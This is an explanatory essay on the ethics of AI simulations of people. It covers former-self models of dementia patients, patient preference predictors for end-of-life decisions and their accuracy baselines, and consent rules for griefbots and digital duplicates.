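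Tober therefore wants every publicly funded companion project to report how workers used the time it saved. If an AI call saves a worker 20 minutes in the morning, the home should be able to report whether the worker spent that time with Ruth.

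## Models of a living person's former self

For example, under Manevich and Haber's proposal, a husband would talk with a simulation of his wife as she was ten years ago, while she lived in a care home with dementia. The person with dementia would not use the model and might know nothing about it.

### The PremorbidBot

In April 2026, Manevich and Haber proposed the PremorbidBot, which would draw on a person's letters, social media posts and recordings, and on stories from the family. Because it had not been built, they predicted its benefits and harms from research into griefbots and carers' grief.

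One hoped-for benefit is that talking with the model may help a carer remember the person as they were before dementia. After a death, a survivor's impression of the person can stop changing, but a carer's impression keeps changing. A husband's memories of doing the crossword with his wife, for example, compete with his experience of her now accusing him of stealing. Talking with the model might also make him less lonely, and its replies might acknowledge his grief when his friends do not.

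His wife could benefit indirectly if he became a calmer carer. Manevich and Haber also suggest that a model based on her earlier values and preferences could help others understand what she needs now. A nurse who learned from the model that she always slept with the window open could try opening it. But the family could find the same fact in her letters without wondering whether it was made up. The model might also give her children a shared reminder of who she was, or they might argue if they asked it the same question and got different answers.

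### Competing with the living person

Unlike a griefbot, which imitates someone who has died, a model of a living person's former self could draw a relative away from that person. Manevich and Haber consider this risk high. For example, a woman with dementia may no longer ask about her husband's day or understand his jokes, and she may beg to go home every afternoon. A model of her former self would show none of these changes. An hour with it could make his next visit to her feel worse by comparison, and he might start to visit less.

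She would then lose company that may have been keeping her calm, and he would lose practice at the things they can still do together, such as singing or holding hands.

A model could also improve visits, because a man who can talk to it about his day might expect less of his wife and enjoy seeing her more. Researchers could test this by recording how often carers visit, and how the visits go, before and after the carers get access to a model.

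When his wife died, the model would become a griefbot without any change to the software, and a habit he formed during her illness could continue into his bereavement. If the company closed while she was still alive, he would lose the simulation when he was already grieving her decline.

### The five ALIVE conditions

Manevich and Haber argue that responsible use requires meeting all five conditions they propose, whose initials spell ALIVE. They leave the practical details to later research, so the tests in the last column are only examples.

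| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and consent | Informed consent from the carer and from the represented person or a valid surrogate, with regular reviews | Someone other than the relative who wants the model confirms the represented person's consent |
| Living presence | A design that puts contact with the living person first | Visits and calls do not fall after the carer starts using the model |
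| Intended benefit | Demonstrable benefit to both people | The carer's grief eases, and the person with dementia also gains, for example by being less distressed during visits |
| Vigilance against harm | Monitoring for dependence, displacement and a distorted picture of the person | The carer and a clinician agree in advance which warning signs will stop use, and check for them monthly |
| Equity and accountability | Fair access, data protection and clear responsibility | The price does not shut out poorer families, and the contract says who owns the data, who answers for harm and what happens if the service closes |

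The third condition is the hardest to meet because nobody can demonstrate a benefit before anyone has used a model. Taken literally, it would forbid even the first trial. Manevich and Haber therefore treat unproven use as experimental and require professional oversight.

It is reasonable to require that the model benefit both people, because it impersonates the wife and needs her private letters. A husband does not have to show that his wife gains anything when he sees a therapist, but a therapist does neither of these things.

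The conditions, like the safeguards for griefbots, would have little effect on a daughter who pastes her mother's old emails into a general chatbot at home.

### A trial of shared reminiscence

The nearest trial evidence comes from a website called Living Memory Home for Dementia Care Pairs, which does not imitate anyone. In *Digital Reminiscence for Predeath Grief Among Family Caregivers of Patients With Dementia*, Falzarano, Greenfield and colleagues (2026) recruited 68 people in the United States who were caring for a relative or friend with mild to moderate dementia, and randomly assigned half of them to the full site. The carer and the person with dementia could use it to add captions to old photographs, make a picture gallery and answer questions about each stage of the person's life.

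The other 34 carers received the same caregiving advice but wrote journal entries about the present, in response to prompts such as "What's on your mind today?" The researchers asked both groups to log in six times over two weeks.

On a grief scale from 12 to 60, where higher scores are worse, the carers' average fell from 25.1 to 21.8 in the reminiscence group and rose from 23.4 to 23.9 in the comparison group. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (P = 0.03), but the difference between the final scores was not (P = 0.19). The reminiscence group started with worse grief, and this gap accounts for a little under half of the difference between the changes. Some of the group's improvement may have happened anyway, because scores that are high partly by chance tend to fall.

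Falzarano and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. A conventional two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.06 for the change in grief, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. They acknowledge that they tested several outcomes without adjusting for the increased chance of a false positive. The change in relationship quality did not differ significantly between the groups.

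Fourteen of the 68 carers did not complete the study, and ten never logged in. The carers' average age was 49, and only ten were caring for a husband or wife. In *Digital Reminiscence Therapy for Caregivers of Family Members With Dementia*, a commentary on the trial, Walsh, Samuels and Arnold (2026) doubt that older spouses would find the site as easy to use, and add that a spouse's grief may differ from a son's or daughter's.

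Even a conclusive result would have been weak evidence about former-self models, because the carers reminisced with the person, not an imitation. One participant said the questions brought up "memories that I had never heard", according to Weill Cornell Medicine's *Reminiscing May Ease Grief When Caring for Persons with Dementia*. A former-self model could not recover memories that the family had never recorded, though it could invent false ones. If the website did ease grief, it may have done so by drawing carers towards the living person, whereas Manevich and Haber fear that a PremorbidBot would do the opposite.

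Shared reminiscence would therefore be a good comparison in a trial of former-self models. Both groups could collect the same photographs and stories, but only one would talk with a model made from them. The Living Memory Home team is planning an eight-week trial of its site and wants to develop ways to measure grief in people with dementia themselves.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

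A carer who talks every evening with a model of his wife's former self will probably eventually ask it about a real decision, such as whether she should move into a care home. Manevich and Haber worry that a model might produce a request to "end suffering" and that a relative might act on it. The patient is still alive, and her current wishes may differ from the model's answers.

When a patient lacks capacity and has left no instructions, doctors often ask a relative to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. Relatives often misjudge what the patient would have wanted. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), which cites a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports that in studies of scenarios involving dementia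 or similar conditions, median agreement between relatives and patients was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" to reduce these errors. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds and the treatment they would want. A statistical model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's choice from the choices of similar people. Critics objected that a patient's age and religion are not their reasons for refusing a ventilator.

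Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own writing and records. Their paper, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. A family could build a PremorbidBot from much the same data, but the predictor has a much narrower purpose. It could give this woman's family more information about her wishes without imitating her voice or keeping them company.

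Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues published the first working test of a machine-learning predictor in 2025. Starke and Jox had earlier criticised the personalised version in "Potentially perilous preference parrots". The team trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One used demographic facts, another added information likely to be in medical records, and the third added personal values. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025).

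The partners were right about 58% of the time, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure about the study. The hosts also say that demographic facts, such as age and sex, were the strongest predictors. If so, the models' accuracy came largely from the group patterns that critics of the original predictor had objected to.

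Language models have had similar results. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4, now an old model, predicted about 70% of patients' choices after seeing a sample of their other answers. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. If participants saw the prototype's recommendations before they answered, this is a weaker result than predicting their answers.

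*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an AI interviewed 1,052 people and language models then simulated their answers to a social survey. The simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The paper suggests that a medical predictor with 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives, but the study's 85% is not the share of answers matched. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the simulations would have matched 68% of their answers (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the figure for relatives.

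### Why accuracy needs a baseline

Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with advanced dementia would have wanted antibiotics for pneumonia. A doctor who knew nothing about them and assumed that they all wanted antibiotics would be right about 80. A model that was right about 75 would be less accurate than the doctor, even though it would be more accurate than relatives who were right about 68.

The Swiss result looks more modest beside a baseline of this kind. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that 65.2% of people aged 58 and over in Switzerland wanted to be resuscitated. The figure comes from the same survey programme that Starke's team used, though perhaps not the same respondents, so it is only a rough guide. An accuracy of 70.6% would mean about one more correct prediction for every 19 patients than always guessing "yes".

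By the same standard, the partners did worse than someone who always guessed "yes". However, many answered "I don't know". If 15% did so and the researchers counted these answers as wrong, the partners who gave an answer were right 68% of the time. Admitting ignorance can also be useful because it gives doctors a reason to look for other evidence.

Overall accuracy doesn't show which patients the mistakes harm. In the pneumonia example, always giving antibiotics goes against the wishes of all 20 patients who would have refused them. A model that is right about 75 of the 100 patients could be right about 15 of those 20 and 60 of the other 80. If doctors followed it, they would respect most of the refusals, but 20 people would go without treatment they wanted. Researchers should therefore publish the error rate for each group as well as the baseline. They should also check whether accuracy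 is lower for marginalised patients, whose preferences are often missing from medical records.

Preferences can also change or rest on mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. In the Swiss survey, only 9.3% of people knew that a 70-year-old is very unlikely to survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, even with CPR. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely not to want CPR. Even a perfectly accurate model of stated preferences would reproduce choices that people might have reversed if they had known the odds.

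Earp and colleagues accept that a predictor should aim for the treatment that best fits a person's deeper values. A patient's fear of needles, for instance, should not rule out an injected medicine she would otherwise want. This goal is sensible, but tests that compare predictions with people's stated choices do not measure whether a predictor meets it.

Relatives can also get better at predicting a patient's preferences. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study of 50 pairs of patients and relatives, in which prior discussion of the patient's preferences was associated with a 29% increase in the relative's accuracy. In a later study, relatives predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. Families could have such conversations without an AI model while dementia is still mild.

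### The patient's own words

The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) that if a patient's files contain good evidence of what she would want, her family should read that evidence rather than use a personalised predictor. If the files contain none, the predictor will rely on patterns from other people, though its answers will seem to be based on knowledge of her. Fine-tuning also discards useful context, such as when the patient wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking.

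Marchegiani proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead. It would search the patient's files and show relevant statements word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against a treatment. The family and doctors would then decide how much each statement mattered.

In an example from Earp and colleagues, a predictor might justify its answer by citing a 1990 email in which John was sad that a friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, and wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family would first have to check that the email existed. A retriever would show them the email itself, so they could go straight to considering how much John had changed since 1990.

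Marchegiani's dilemma doesn't quite cover people who leave hundreds of weak clues but no clear statement. A model might combine these clues better than an exhausted relative could, but these are also the cases in which the family would find the result hardest to check. Earp and colleagues answer doubts about whether language models are accurate enough by quoting another ethicist's advice, "let's build them and find out". This is reasonable if researchers compare each predictor with a retriever and with the most common choice.

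### Whose values should count

Even a perfect prediction of what someone would once have chosen settles a decision about her care only if her earlier values should govern it. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1990s, often using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed painting and liked mystery novels, though she seemed to jump between pages at random. Suppose that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia.

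Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that doctors should respect Margo's earlier decision. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a painting session, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but Dworkin held that she still has an interest in it going the way she wanted. A person who valued independence above everything may reasonably care how her life ends, even if she will not remember caring.

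Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes, with no such overall plan. Margo would have signed the document without knowing what dementia would be like for her, and she can no longer reconsider it. Dresser thought carers should give priority to the patient's present interests. Margo is enjoying her life, so on this view doctors should treat the pneumonia.

Agnieszka Jaworska took a different approach in "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999). She argued that many people with dementia can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who values helping others thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may feel proud when she helps and ashamed when she does not. She can hold this value without remembering her whole life. Jaworska concluded that carers should help such people live by their current values, including by planning practical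 steps that the person no longer can.

A former-self model would have a different role under each view. Dworkin would care about the earlier Margo's values, but his argument is strongest when she has made an actual decision. A model's prediction that she would have refused antibiotics is only evidence about a decision she never made. For Dresser, the prediction would matter little compared with Margo's evident pleasure in her life. On Jaworska's view, the model could help staff interpret Margo's behaviour. If Margo became upset whenever someone tidied her paints, information about her past might suggest why, and staff could see from her reaction whether the suggestion was right.

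Earp and colleagues are closer to Dworkin, because they want to predict the values patients held when they last had capacity. They add that a patient's current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right. The case for giving these attitudes priority is strongest when a decision is irreversible and the only evidence of the earlier self's wishes is a prediction that is right about 70% of the time.

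The earlier self also has no clear end date, because dementia often develops for years before diagnosis. A model built from letters written during those years may therefore reflect the illness. Using only letters written at least ten years before diagnosis might leave out the time a woman spent nursing her own mother through dementia, which could have shaped her wishes more than anything else.

### The "digital twin" label

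Earp and colleagues liken their predictor to a "digital psychological twin". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that this language is misleading. In engineering, a digital twin is a virtual model of a physical system that continuously receives data from it. A car's dashboard display meets this definition, but a detailed three-dimensional model of the car that never updates does not. A former-self model doesn't meet it either, because its builder deliberately leaves out all data from after the illness began.

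Annoni and colleagues then consider three looser meanings of "twin" and conclude that current systems satisfy none of them.

1. The model might write what the person would write. In an experiment with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, readers saw his answers to ten questions alongside four answers to each from a model trained on his work. Experts and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell which were his.
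2. The model might have the information that made the person who they were, and act consistently across work, friendships and family life. But even a large archive holds only a small part of a life and leaves out most private thoughts.
3. The model might have experiences like the person's own. They consider it almost certain that language models have no conscious experience.

The first objection is the most likely to weaken as software improves, because the Dennett experiment used a version of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The second would remain, because better software still could not recover thoughts that nobody recorded.

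Annoni and colleagues consider commercial griefbots perhaps the most ethically troubling case, because companies market them to grieving people as preserving someone's "essence". They also warn about calling a system a patient's "psychological twin" in a hospital. A daughter who hears a model of her mother described this way may defer to its predictions even when she has information it lacks. Developers might also work on copying the mother's mannerisms instead of making the predictions more useful. A hospital could reduce both risks by presenting a prediction as a written estimate, without the patient's name, face or voice.

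In their reply to critics, Earp and colleagues defend the predictor more than the word "twin". They argue that it can provide useful information without consciousness or a full understanding of the patient's reasons, and that relatives' memories are also incomplete. They want relatives and clinicians to remain responsible for the decision, and would let families ignore the prediction. This is a good defence of a limited tool, but those limits make the tool less like a twin.

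Some of the same ethicists have suggested replacing "digital twin" with "AI SIM", short for an AI simulation of an individual mind, because a twin is a separate individual, whereas the model simulates one particular person. Annoni and colleagues think the new name still exaggerates the psychological likeness. They prefer to describe the systems as role-playing, or as "linguistic pattern engines", and call for research on how different labels affect users. Researchers could give relatives a letter from the patient, show them the same contradictory prediction under different names, and count how often the relatives follow the prediction.

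## Whose consent is needed, and what it can settle

So far, the person who wants to use a personal model has usually been the one who decides whether to make it. For *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), Shi and DiFranzo read the public pages of 93 services, including griefbots, online memorials, pet memorials and general tools for copying a voice or personality. Fifty-three relied on the customer's word that the upload was legitimate, while only 14 centred on people recording themselves.

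A customer can accept a company's terms only for herself, not for her late father, a brother who hates the idea or the friends whose messages are on her father's phone.

### What each person can permit

The represented person has the most to decide, and permission for one use doesn't imply permission for another. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, give the example of someone who would let relatives read their diary but would not want an AI to write new statements from it in their name. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (2026), an article about simulated people in *Star Trek*, treats these uses differently because surveillance and profiling let people learn or infer things about someone, while a simulation gives them a responsive substitute to interact with. Someone who leaves letters to his children has not obviously agreed to be simulated.

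Users need to be able to refuse a model. In a story by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, a son has no way to refuse his dead father's bot, which keeps emailing him. Michael Bommer's family had a better arrangement. His wife was unsure whether she would use his Eternos model, but according to a German report that Shi and DiFranzo cite, she would own it and could delete it.

Relatives who don't use the model may object to it on their own behalf, as when a sister wants her photographs kept out of it. They may also object because of what they think the dead person would have wanted, and in that case they are giving evidence about someone else's wishes.

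Other people who appear in the data are the easiest to overlook. A text conversation includes messages someone else wrote, and a father's own messages may mention a niece's miscarriage or a friend's debts. Removing the other person's messages would leave these private details in the father's, so the builder would also have to search for names and leave out whole episodes.

| Use | Represented person | User | Relative who objects | People in the messages |
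|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which letters, messages and recordings may go in | Whether the company keeps the user's chats | Their own photographs and recordings | Their side of each conversation |
| Voice | Playback only, or cloning too | Whether to hear it | Whether it may ring them | Their voices on shared recordings |
| New speech | Whether the model may compose sentences, and on what subjects | Whether to receive invented replies | Statements about them | Stories and secrets about them |
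| Audience | Family, friends or the public | Who may read the chats | Whether it appears where they will meet it | Whether strangers may see their words |
| Duration | An end date or a review date | Freedom to stop at any time | How long they must put up with contact (ideally none) | Whether they can withdraw later |
| Commercial use | Advertising, resale, training other systems | Advertisements in the replies | Use of family pictures in marketing | Any use beyond the family |
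| Deletion | Who may delete the model, and which recordings must survive | Deleting their own account and chats | Removal of their material | Removal of their material |

A company could not sensibly ask everyone about every item, but if it uses one tick-box for all the items, the family learns almost nothing about what the person agreed to.

### Whether the dead can be wronged

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because once it comes we no longer exist. On that reasoning, a griefbot cannot harm the dead person it imitates, who will never hear it or be embarrassed by it.

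But if a man promises his dying wife that he will scatter her ashes at sea and then puts them out with the rubbish, most people would say that he wronged someone. The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg argued that the victim is the woman as she was when alive. She cared about something that would happen after her death, and her husband defeated that interest. Critics ask when the harm occurred, since she noticed nothing while alive and did not exist afterwards. Pitcher answered that while she was alive it was already true that her wish would not be carried out, though nobody knew it yet.

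On this account, whether a griefbot wrongs someone depends on what that person cared about. A man who loved the idea of advising his grandchildren for ever has lost nothing, but one who spent his life correcting misquotations has a serious complaint about a bot that attributes to him words he never said. Families therefore have a reason to find out what the person cared about.

Lindemann describes a stronger claim by Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi. They regard a person's digital traces as an "informational body" that constitutes the person's identity, and they consider control over one's identity essential to being human. A griefbot company is likely to alter that body because it needs revenue. Their argument seems too broad, because a eulogy also alters the picture of the dead without their consent. It is more persuasive when someone else profits from the alteration, as when a simulated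 grandmother recommends a delivery service.

The proposed right not to be simulated rests on a person's authority over whether they are simulated, and does not require proof of later harm. This seems right for the living. A woman who finds that a colleague has been chatting with a model of her can object even if he told nobody. Extending the right to the dead requires showing that a person's authority continues after death.

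Another argument for respecting people's wishes after they die doesn't require the dead to have any interests. Living people behave differently if they expect others to ignore those wishes. A father who suspects that someone will turn his messages into a chatbot after he dies may write to his daughter less frankly.

### Silence and next of kin

Most people who have died left no instructions about AI models of themselves. According to Polskie Radio (2025), Tomasz Hollanek told a Polish news agency that nobody can obtain consent from the dead and that a griefbot can speak in a person's name without their approval. Someone who died in 2010 without forbidding such a model did not thereby give permission, because the technology barely existed then.

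If a man dies without saying whether he would accept a griefbot of himself, forbidding one will sometimes deprive his widow of something he would happily have agreed to, and allowing one will sometimes attribute words to a man who would have hated it. The widow has other ways to remember him, and he can no longer object, so his silence should not be treated as permission to clone his voice or simulate him in a public performance. A private tool that searches his letters and shows them unchanged needs much less justification, because it adds little to what she could do by reading them.

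The ethicists John Danaher and Sven Nyholm suggested in 2024 that people keep an interest in how others use their likeness for a limited time after death, perhaps about 70 years, by analogy with copyright. A mourner would be dead before such a period ended. A time limit also doesn't answer every objection to simulating historical figures. *Where extended reality and AI may take us* describes a panel discussion that included a simulated Alan Turing. An audience member objected, with some emotion, that the organisers had no official permission to resurrect an icon of the queer community. The organisers had not thought to ask. They later wondered whether seating him on an ordinary panel had glossed over his treatment as a criminal because of his sexuality. Turing died in 1954, so 70 years have passed, but that worry is about how they portrayed him and doesn't depend on how long ago he died.

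Next of kin already arrange funerals and keep letters, and they usually know more about the person than any company does. But the relative who gives permission is often the one who wants the griefbot. Relatives also don't reliably predict what patients would choose in medical emergencies, and there is no reason to expect them to do much better here. Knowing someone intimately does not give a relative or partner authority to speak for them. Shi and DiFranzo make this point about Joshua Barbeau, who knew his fiancée's style better than most people could. They found no public record that she had agreed to a simulation.

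Parents' permission can be even harder to judge. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, made an AI model of him as part of their campaign for gun control. At first they used it privately to hear his voice again, according to Spitale and Germani. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it publicly. Few people have a better claim to speak about Joaquin than his parents, but making him appear to argue a political case himself goes further, and he could not approve it.

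One way to limit family power is "bounded succession", a term from *Who Owns the Dead?* (Pacheco da Silva, Feferbaum and Salgado, 2026). Heirs might, for example, inherit the power to delete or refuse a model, but not to license it to an advertiser. The paper lists bounded succession alongside choice before death, the integrity of the dead person's persona and accountability for platforms.

Consent can also start from the family rather than the individual. *What might Confucius say?* (Jecker, Nie and Ho, 2026) takes a Confucian perspective on digital doubles of patients who are newly dead, dying or comatose. That tradition tends to treat serious medical decisions as matters for the whole family. A family-centred approach might make a joint decision more legitimate, but it still needs a way to proceed when the family disagrees.

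### Consent rules compared

Spitale and Germani propose one of the strictest rules. The person should first make an informed decision to have a model while alive, and everyone it implicates should give permission. The person's heirs or estate should then control the model and be able to pause or retire it. It should be for private use, and should preserve what the person left without simulating new memories.

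These conditions would exclude nearly every griefbot in the studies that interviewed users, because those griefbots compose new replies and mostly imitate people who never agreed to it. Spitale and Germani would also exclude the courtroom avatar of Chris Pelkey. They argue that being killed might have changed his outlook, and that no data could include that experience. This is a good reason not to treat the avatar's forgiveness as his own. It applies equally to any griefbot that comments on its subject's death, or on anything else that happened after its subject's last message.

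Requiring everyone's permission would give each person a veto. An estranged cousin who appears in two photographs could block a model that a dying woman had planned with her children, even though removing the photographs would resolve his complaint.

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's principle of mutual consent involves fewer people. The person represented should agree to the model, and each intended user should agree before the company introduces them to it. But they reject Öhman and Floridi's proposal to ban people from re-creating relatives and friends. Even a ban on re-creating only people who had not consented would be "unfeasible", according to the University of Cambridge, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would instead have the service ask whoever holds the data questions such as whether the dead person ever gave instructions about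 their belongings.

A company following their advice must have the user's agreement but need only encourage the user to reflect on the dead person's. This is a large concession, because a determined mourner can click through the questions and has an obvious interest in answering yes. A consent rule could work for companies such as Eternos that record living customers, but it would mostly fail for griefbots that people make at home, where consent is harder to check.

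A 2023 OpenAI policy required a system imitating a private individual to have either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". With a label, users know what they are talking to, but labelling is no substitute for asking the person being imitated.

Danaher and Nyholm tried to find a principle that people with very different ethical views could accept. They hold that making and using a "digital duplicate" is permissible if it meets five conditions:

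1. The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
2. It produces at least some positive value.
3. People who interact with it know what it is.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
5. The situation does not call for the real person's presence.

Their version of consent requires that people know who is copying them and why, see the duplicate before others use it, agree again if its form or purpose changes, and remain free to withdraw. A dead person can do none of this, so even a model that its subject planned carefully meets the first condition less fully each time the company changes it.

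*Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) concludes that people should avoid duplication if Danaher and Nyholm's five conditions are not met. Danaher and Nyholm claimed only that meeting the conditions is enough to make a duplicate permissible. They left open whether a duplicate that fails one of them might be permissible on other grounds. Their argument therefore does not establish whether a griefbot made without prior consent is permissible or wrong.

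The fifth condition matters more in dementia care than in grief, because the person whose voice is cloned may still be alive. A daughter whose clone answers her mother's calls could sometimes be there herself, which a dead husband could not. If the clone answers while she is in a work meeting, she would have been unavailable anyway. But if it replaces her Sunday visit, her mother loses something she may reasonably expect.

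Fenwick and Jurcys want to add legal control over the underlying data, which would be private by default and belong to the person it describes. Jurcys co-founded a personal data company, so he has a commercial interest in this approach. The proposal is clearest when an employer makes an AI model of a living employee. It is less helpful for a family's messages, because each message describes or comes from several people, who may want different things.

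The broadest attempt at agreement began with a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025, according to *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025), the first version of their paper. The journal version, *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), has 23 authors, including Nyholm and Jurcys. They judge each use by its potential harm and by whether the risks are proportionate to its purpose. Permission to use information is one of four supporting values, alongside transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each can vary by field, for example between medicine and entertainment.

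This flexibility suits personal models, because a private memorial and a medical predictor carry different risks. It also leaves the hardest cases to judgement, so people who accept the framework could still disagree about how much a missing permission matters in grief. The journal version's subtitle, "towards an international consensus", is more accurate than the first version's, "an International Ethical Consensus".

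### Consent when someone has dementia

The consent problem depends on whom the model imitates. A caregiver who clones her own voice can consent to being imitated, but the mother she cares for may be unable to consent to hearing it. With a former-self model, the person being imitated may be unable to consent, so Manevich and Haber would accept permission from a valid surrogate.

Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, so a diagnosis of dementia does not show that someone lacks it. A woman may understand that her grandchildren will one day listen to recordings of her stories, and agree to make them, but not grasp that software could use the recordings to imitate her voice saying things she never said. An assessor could play her a short sample of her cloned voice describing an invented holiday, then ask what she had heard and who might use it. If she insisted that she must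 have forgotten the holiday, she would not have understood. If she understood and said no, her refusal should be final.

The best time to ask for consent is soon after diagnosis, or earlier, but people cannot describe technology that does not exist yet. Someone who wrote in 2016 that her family could use her recordings "however they like" was probably imagining playback. It is safer to assume she agreed only to that, because the family can keep the recordings and wait, but nobody can take back what a model has told her children. A more useful document would state purposes and limits. For example, she might write that her husband may talk with a model at home, that nobody may consult it about her treatment, and that her sister should decide about anything she had not foreseen. She could also refuse altogether, as in the "do not bot me" clause that the legal scholar Edina Harbinja and colleagues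 have proposed.

If a woman with dementia left no instructions about an AI model of herself, a surrogate may have to decide for her. The obvious surrogate is often the husband who wants the model, so someone else should confirm what she would have wanted. The surrogate should also consider her present interests, because her husband's comfort alone is a weak reason to consent for her.

People who lack capacity can still show what they want. Assent is willing participation, such as smiling and talking back to a simulated daughter. This is not consent, because the person may believe that the daughter is really there. Dissent requires less understanding. A resident who pulls off the headphones wants the sound to stop, whatever she thinks it is, so staff should stop it.

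That should hold even if she gave permission years earlier. She agreed to a simulated husband because she expected it to comfort her, and it isn't doing that if she now cries whenever she hears it. Ronald Dworkin's view that a person's earlier values should govern her care gives little reason to continue. Giving permission for something doesn't usually mean wanting it to happen regardless, so stopping doesn't go against anything she cared about.

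A former-self model can also upset the person it imitates. A woman with dementia might overhear her husband laughing in the next room with someone who has her voice. He should turn the model off, and if she stays anxious about the other woman, he should leave it off until the anxiety passes. He need not delete it at once, especially if she had wanted her children to have it after her death.

The reverse case is more difficult. Suppose a man wrote, while well, that nobody should ever fool him with an imitation of his wife. Now that he has dementia, he is calm only when he hears one. Dworkin would take the refusal seriously, while Rebecca Dresser would give more weight to the man's present calm. His carers should first find out whether music, company or a real recording of her works as well, because any of these might calm him without breaking his instruction.

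### What consent leaves open

Shi and DiFranzo argue that even excellent consent cannot govern a model for its whole existence. The person agrees to one system at one moment, but the company may later replace the language model, a relative may inherit the account, or someone may post the output online. Bommer took part fully in making his Eternos model, but he could not approve what a later version would say. According to the company, the model relied partly on outside language models, which their makers can change.

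The provider also decides what people can upload, what the model may say, how long to keep the data and who can shut the model down. The person the model represents may not have agreed to any of these terms, or may have agreed to terms that the provider later changes.

Pets make the argument clearer because no one can claim that the animal consented. Shi and DiFranzo imagine two people who looked after a dog together. One uploads their photographs and sets up messages in the dog's voice. The other likes the photographs in a memorial but can't bear the messages. The company in effect lets the account holder decide. None of the 17 pet services in the audit explained what would happen in such a dispute.

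The 53 services for people were little better. Of these, 51 gave little or no clear public information about consent or authority, and 49 gave little or none about how to object. Across all 93 services, only 11 described a clear process for reporting impersonation or requesting removal, and 18 showed no way to object at all. One person did most of the coding, mainly from English-language pages. Some companies may have better procedures behind a login, where relatives without an account cannot see them.

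Shi and DiFranzo would give people like him "standing", meaning a right to have the provider receive their objection, preserve the disputed material, state who authorised the model and explain its decision. They would not get an automatic veto. This seems a better balance than ignoring them or requiring their permission. But Shi and DiFranzo do not say how the dispute should end, and the provider reviewing the objection would lose a subscription if the objector won.

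When AI recreations of the dead are made public, relatives need a way to object. In March 2024, synthetic videos showed the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father asked for their removal, saying that nobody had consulted the family. According to later reports, the videos were taken down, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that every platform had removed them or prevented new uploads. Labelling the videos as AI-generated would not have addressed the father's complaint, and the words would not have been Qiao's own even if his father had given permission.

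### A family that disagrees

Colin, an imaginary retired joiner, spent his last three months recording 40 stories for an archive. He recorded one story three times because he kept getting a workmate's name wrong. The archive only plays back recordings, like the memory services Kozlovski and colleagues describe. The form he signed let his family keep and listen to the recordings.

After he dies, his daughter Beth wants a model of him that she can talk with in the evenings, as well as the archive. She plans to clone his voice from the recordings and add eleven years of messages from the family group chat. Her brother Rob objects that their father agreed to tell his own stories, not to have a computer make them up. The chat also contains Rob's messages about his divorce, and he does not want his two young sons to hear their grandfather's voice at Beth's house.

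Colin gave permission for storage, playback and a family audience. Nobody asked him about cloning, new speech or use of the chat, so he neither permitted nor refused them. Spitale and Germani's rules would allow the archive and forbid the griefbot. Under Danaher and Nyholm's principle, the missing consent leaves open whether the griefbot is permissible. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would have the service prompt Beth to think about what her father wanted, and would protect Rob from any contact with the model. Shi and DiFranzo would let Rob give his views.

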